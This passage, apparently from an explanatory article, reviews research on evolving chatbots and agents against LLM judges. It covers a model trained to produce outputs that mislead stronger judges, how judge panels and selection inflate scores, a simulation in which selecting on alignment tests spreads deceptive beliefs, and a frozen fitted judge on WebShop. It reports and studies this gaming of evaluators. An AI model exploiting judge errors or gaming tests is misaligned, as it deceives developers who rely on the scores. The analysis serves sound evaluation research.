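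Fixed checks work best against traits that a program can measure. If every reply must have nearly the same length, selection can't act on length. DebateQD's word limit on arguments constrains length directly. In the calculation above, removing the favoured trait raises the late gain in quality from 0.24 to 0.44. No simple rule can measure a tone of authority, though, and selection may act more strongly on tone once it can no longer act on length.

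Wahi also kept some cases hidden from the writing model. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of general improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to two more passes. Hidden cases also can't reveal that a prompt exploits the judge's errors if the same judge marks them.

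### A second judge or a panel

Using a different judge for the final test can expose a trait that only the first judge favors. If the evolved chatbot loses its advantage when the judge changes, the developer has good reason to suspect exploitation. Keeping the advantage is weaker evidence against exploitation, since both judges may favor the same trait.

Even a stronger final judge may not help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained against judges that reason before scoring, learned to produce outputs that also misled the stronger gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The experiment trained weights, which gives a search more freedom than editing a prompt, but it shows that an exploit can transfer to judges outside the search.

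Using several judges during the search reduces the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and no panel is worth more than two. In a test with real scoring models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

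Searching through more candidates makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a program generates K candidates and keeps the one the panel rates highest, the panel can overstate that candidate's score, on average, by as much as √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of its error, leaving out any error that affects every answer to a prompt equally. That limit is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. The proof assumes that the errors average zero for each new candidate. Evolution can break this assumption, because children inherit the traits that made their parents' scores too high.

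Disagreement among the judges cannot show how large their shared error is, for the same reason that verdicts alone cannot separate quality from taste. A program that raises an alarm when judges disagree will therefore miss shared errors, which averaging the panel's verdicts cannot remove either.

Afrin and Shihab also had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37 percent of the problems. A single judge picked a correct answer on 7.5 percent of the problems, and using the average score of five judges raised this to 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging clearly reduced how much the chosen answers' scores were overstated, so a panel can make a developer's fitness scores less inflated even when it barely improves her choices. The answers came from a very small model that was usually wrong, and the experiment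 covered selection without evolution.

### Alignment tests as a selection pressure

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examines what happens over many generations if developers keep the AI models that score best on alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal (its effect on the test score) and a true value (its effect on the world). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it improves the score but has a negative true value.

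Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and fitness is the average test signal of the activated beliefs. The program, which uses no language model, selects parents at random, with probabilities based on the exponential of fitness. Children copy their parent's beliefs, and in some versions mutation replaces a belief with another from the common pool.

The share of deceptive beliefs depends most on the correlation between test signal and true value. If the correlation is 0, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and without mutation their share rises to about 35 percent. If it is 1, there are none. At 0.8, about 10 percent are deceptive at the start, and Eicher finds that the share that becomes permanent still varies from run to run. Without mutation, a few early winners supply all later generations, so any harmful beliefs they hold spread with the useful ones.

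A developer watching only the test scores could not tell a good test from a worthless one. Final fitness is between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, while average true value ranges from −0.03 at a correlation of zero to 0.40 at a correlation of 1.

In later versions, Eicher draws beliefs from good, neutral and deceptive groups. Under strong selection, test scores are much higher with mutation than without it. But with mutation, strong selection produces slightly lower true value than weak selection. Eicher also finds it troubling that 32 percent of beliefs end up deceptive when the deceptive group supplies only 10 percent. That comparison exaggerates the rise, because the neutral group also contains beliefs that raise the score and have negative value.

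The last experiments compare changes to the test with an unchanged baseline.

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that target common deceptive beliefs | no clear change | −0.060 | not reported in the text |
| Growing correlation between test signal and true value | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both of these, with mutation | no clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

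The combination reduced deception the most without lowering test scores. Eicher concludes that it also improved the scores, but the results show no such improvement. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Part of the result is built in, because the simulation simply raises the correlation over time, while a real developer has to find a way to improve her judge.

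The simulation suggests that writing new test messages aimed at a known weakness may not improve quality if the judge's preferences stay the same.

Rewriting a judge's criteria does not always improve it. Wahi tried four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules for a judge of code quality, and its agreement with reference scores did not improve. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 cases. The gain is small, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

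### A judge fitted to labelled cases and then frozen

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) evolve the judge before using it to evolve an agent. Their judge is a program that extracts facts from a record of the agent's actions, asks a language model for an assessment and adjusts the resulting score. In the first stage, a model rewrites this program for 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to known rewards. In the second, the judge stays fixed, and its scores and comments guide the evolution of the agent's program.

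The main test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that meets a request. The researchers fitted the judge on 500 labelled clothing purchases and chose its final version with 300 more. They then used it to evolve agents that bought garden, beauty, electronic and grocery products. The judge gave each purchase a pointwise score, and the true rewards stayed hidden until the end.

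The table gives results on shopping tasks that the search did not use, averaged over five runs. Each run started from a basic agent and lasted 40 rounds.

| Guidance | Average reward | Fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent-writing model rates its own programs | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed, hand-written rubric | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Fitted and frozen judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The fitted judge's advantage came mostly from helping the search produce better programs, and little of it came from better choices among finished programs. On the tasks used during the search, perfect selection among the programs evolved with the fixed rubric would have closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

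The final scores also show little sign of exploitation. The fitted judge gave the selected programs an average of 0.75 on the search tasks, slightly below their true reward of 0.78. By contrast, the model that rated its own programs gave them 0.78, though their true reward was 0.61.

The judge still had a weakness that a longer search might exploit. Its average error rose from 0.12 on new clothing purchases to between 0.17 and 0.18 on the other products. In a separate analysis, it gave an average score of 0.40 to 15 purchases that earned nothing, while the fixed rubric gave them 0.15. Complete failures were rare, so this did little harm here, but a search that found a way to fail convincingly could earn a large reward.

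The size of JET's advantage is uncertain. In a second series of five runs, with the same kind of judge and the same starting agent, JET's average reward on new tasks was 0.687, below the 0.701 that the fixed rubric achieved in the main experiment. Fitting still helped within the second series, where the unfitted judge reached 0.333 and a judge with only its prompt fitted reached 0.580.

WebShop also suits a fitted judge unusually well. Rewards depend on features such as product type, colour, size and price, and the same rules applied to clothing and everything else. The judge's code predicted rewards just as accurately without the language model's assessment. Code is unlikely to capture tact or well-expressed uncertainty as easily, and a chatbot developer may have a few dozen labelled conversations instead of 800.

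A judge tuned on only a few labels can seem more accurate than it is. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 labelled cases, and it matched 80 percent of them exactly but only 52 percent of the full set of 54. Teng and colleagues guarded against this by using one set of purchases to choose the judge and another to measure its error.

Freezing the judge keeps scores comparable between generations and prevents it from drifting toward the candidates. But it also leaves every remaining error in place for the search to find, whereas Eicher's simulation did best with a test that kept improving. A developer could combine the two approaches by freezing the judge for a fixed number of generations, then collecting human labels on the latest candidates and refitting the judge before continuing. She would then have to judge the surviving candidates again, because the old and new judges' scores would not be comparable.
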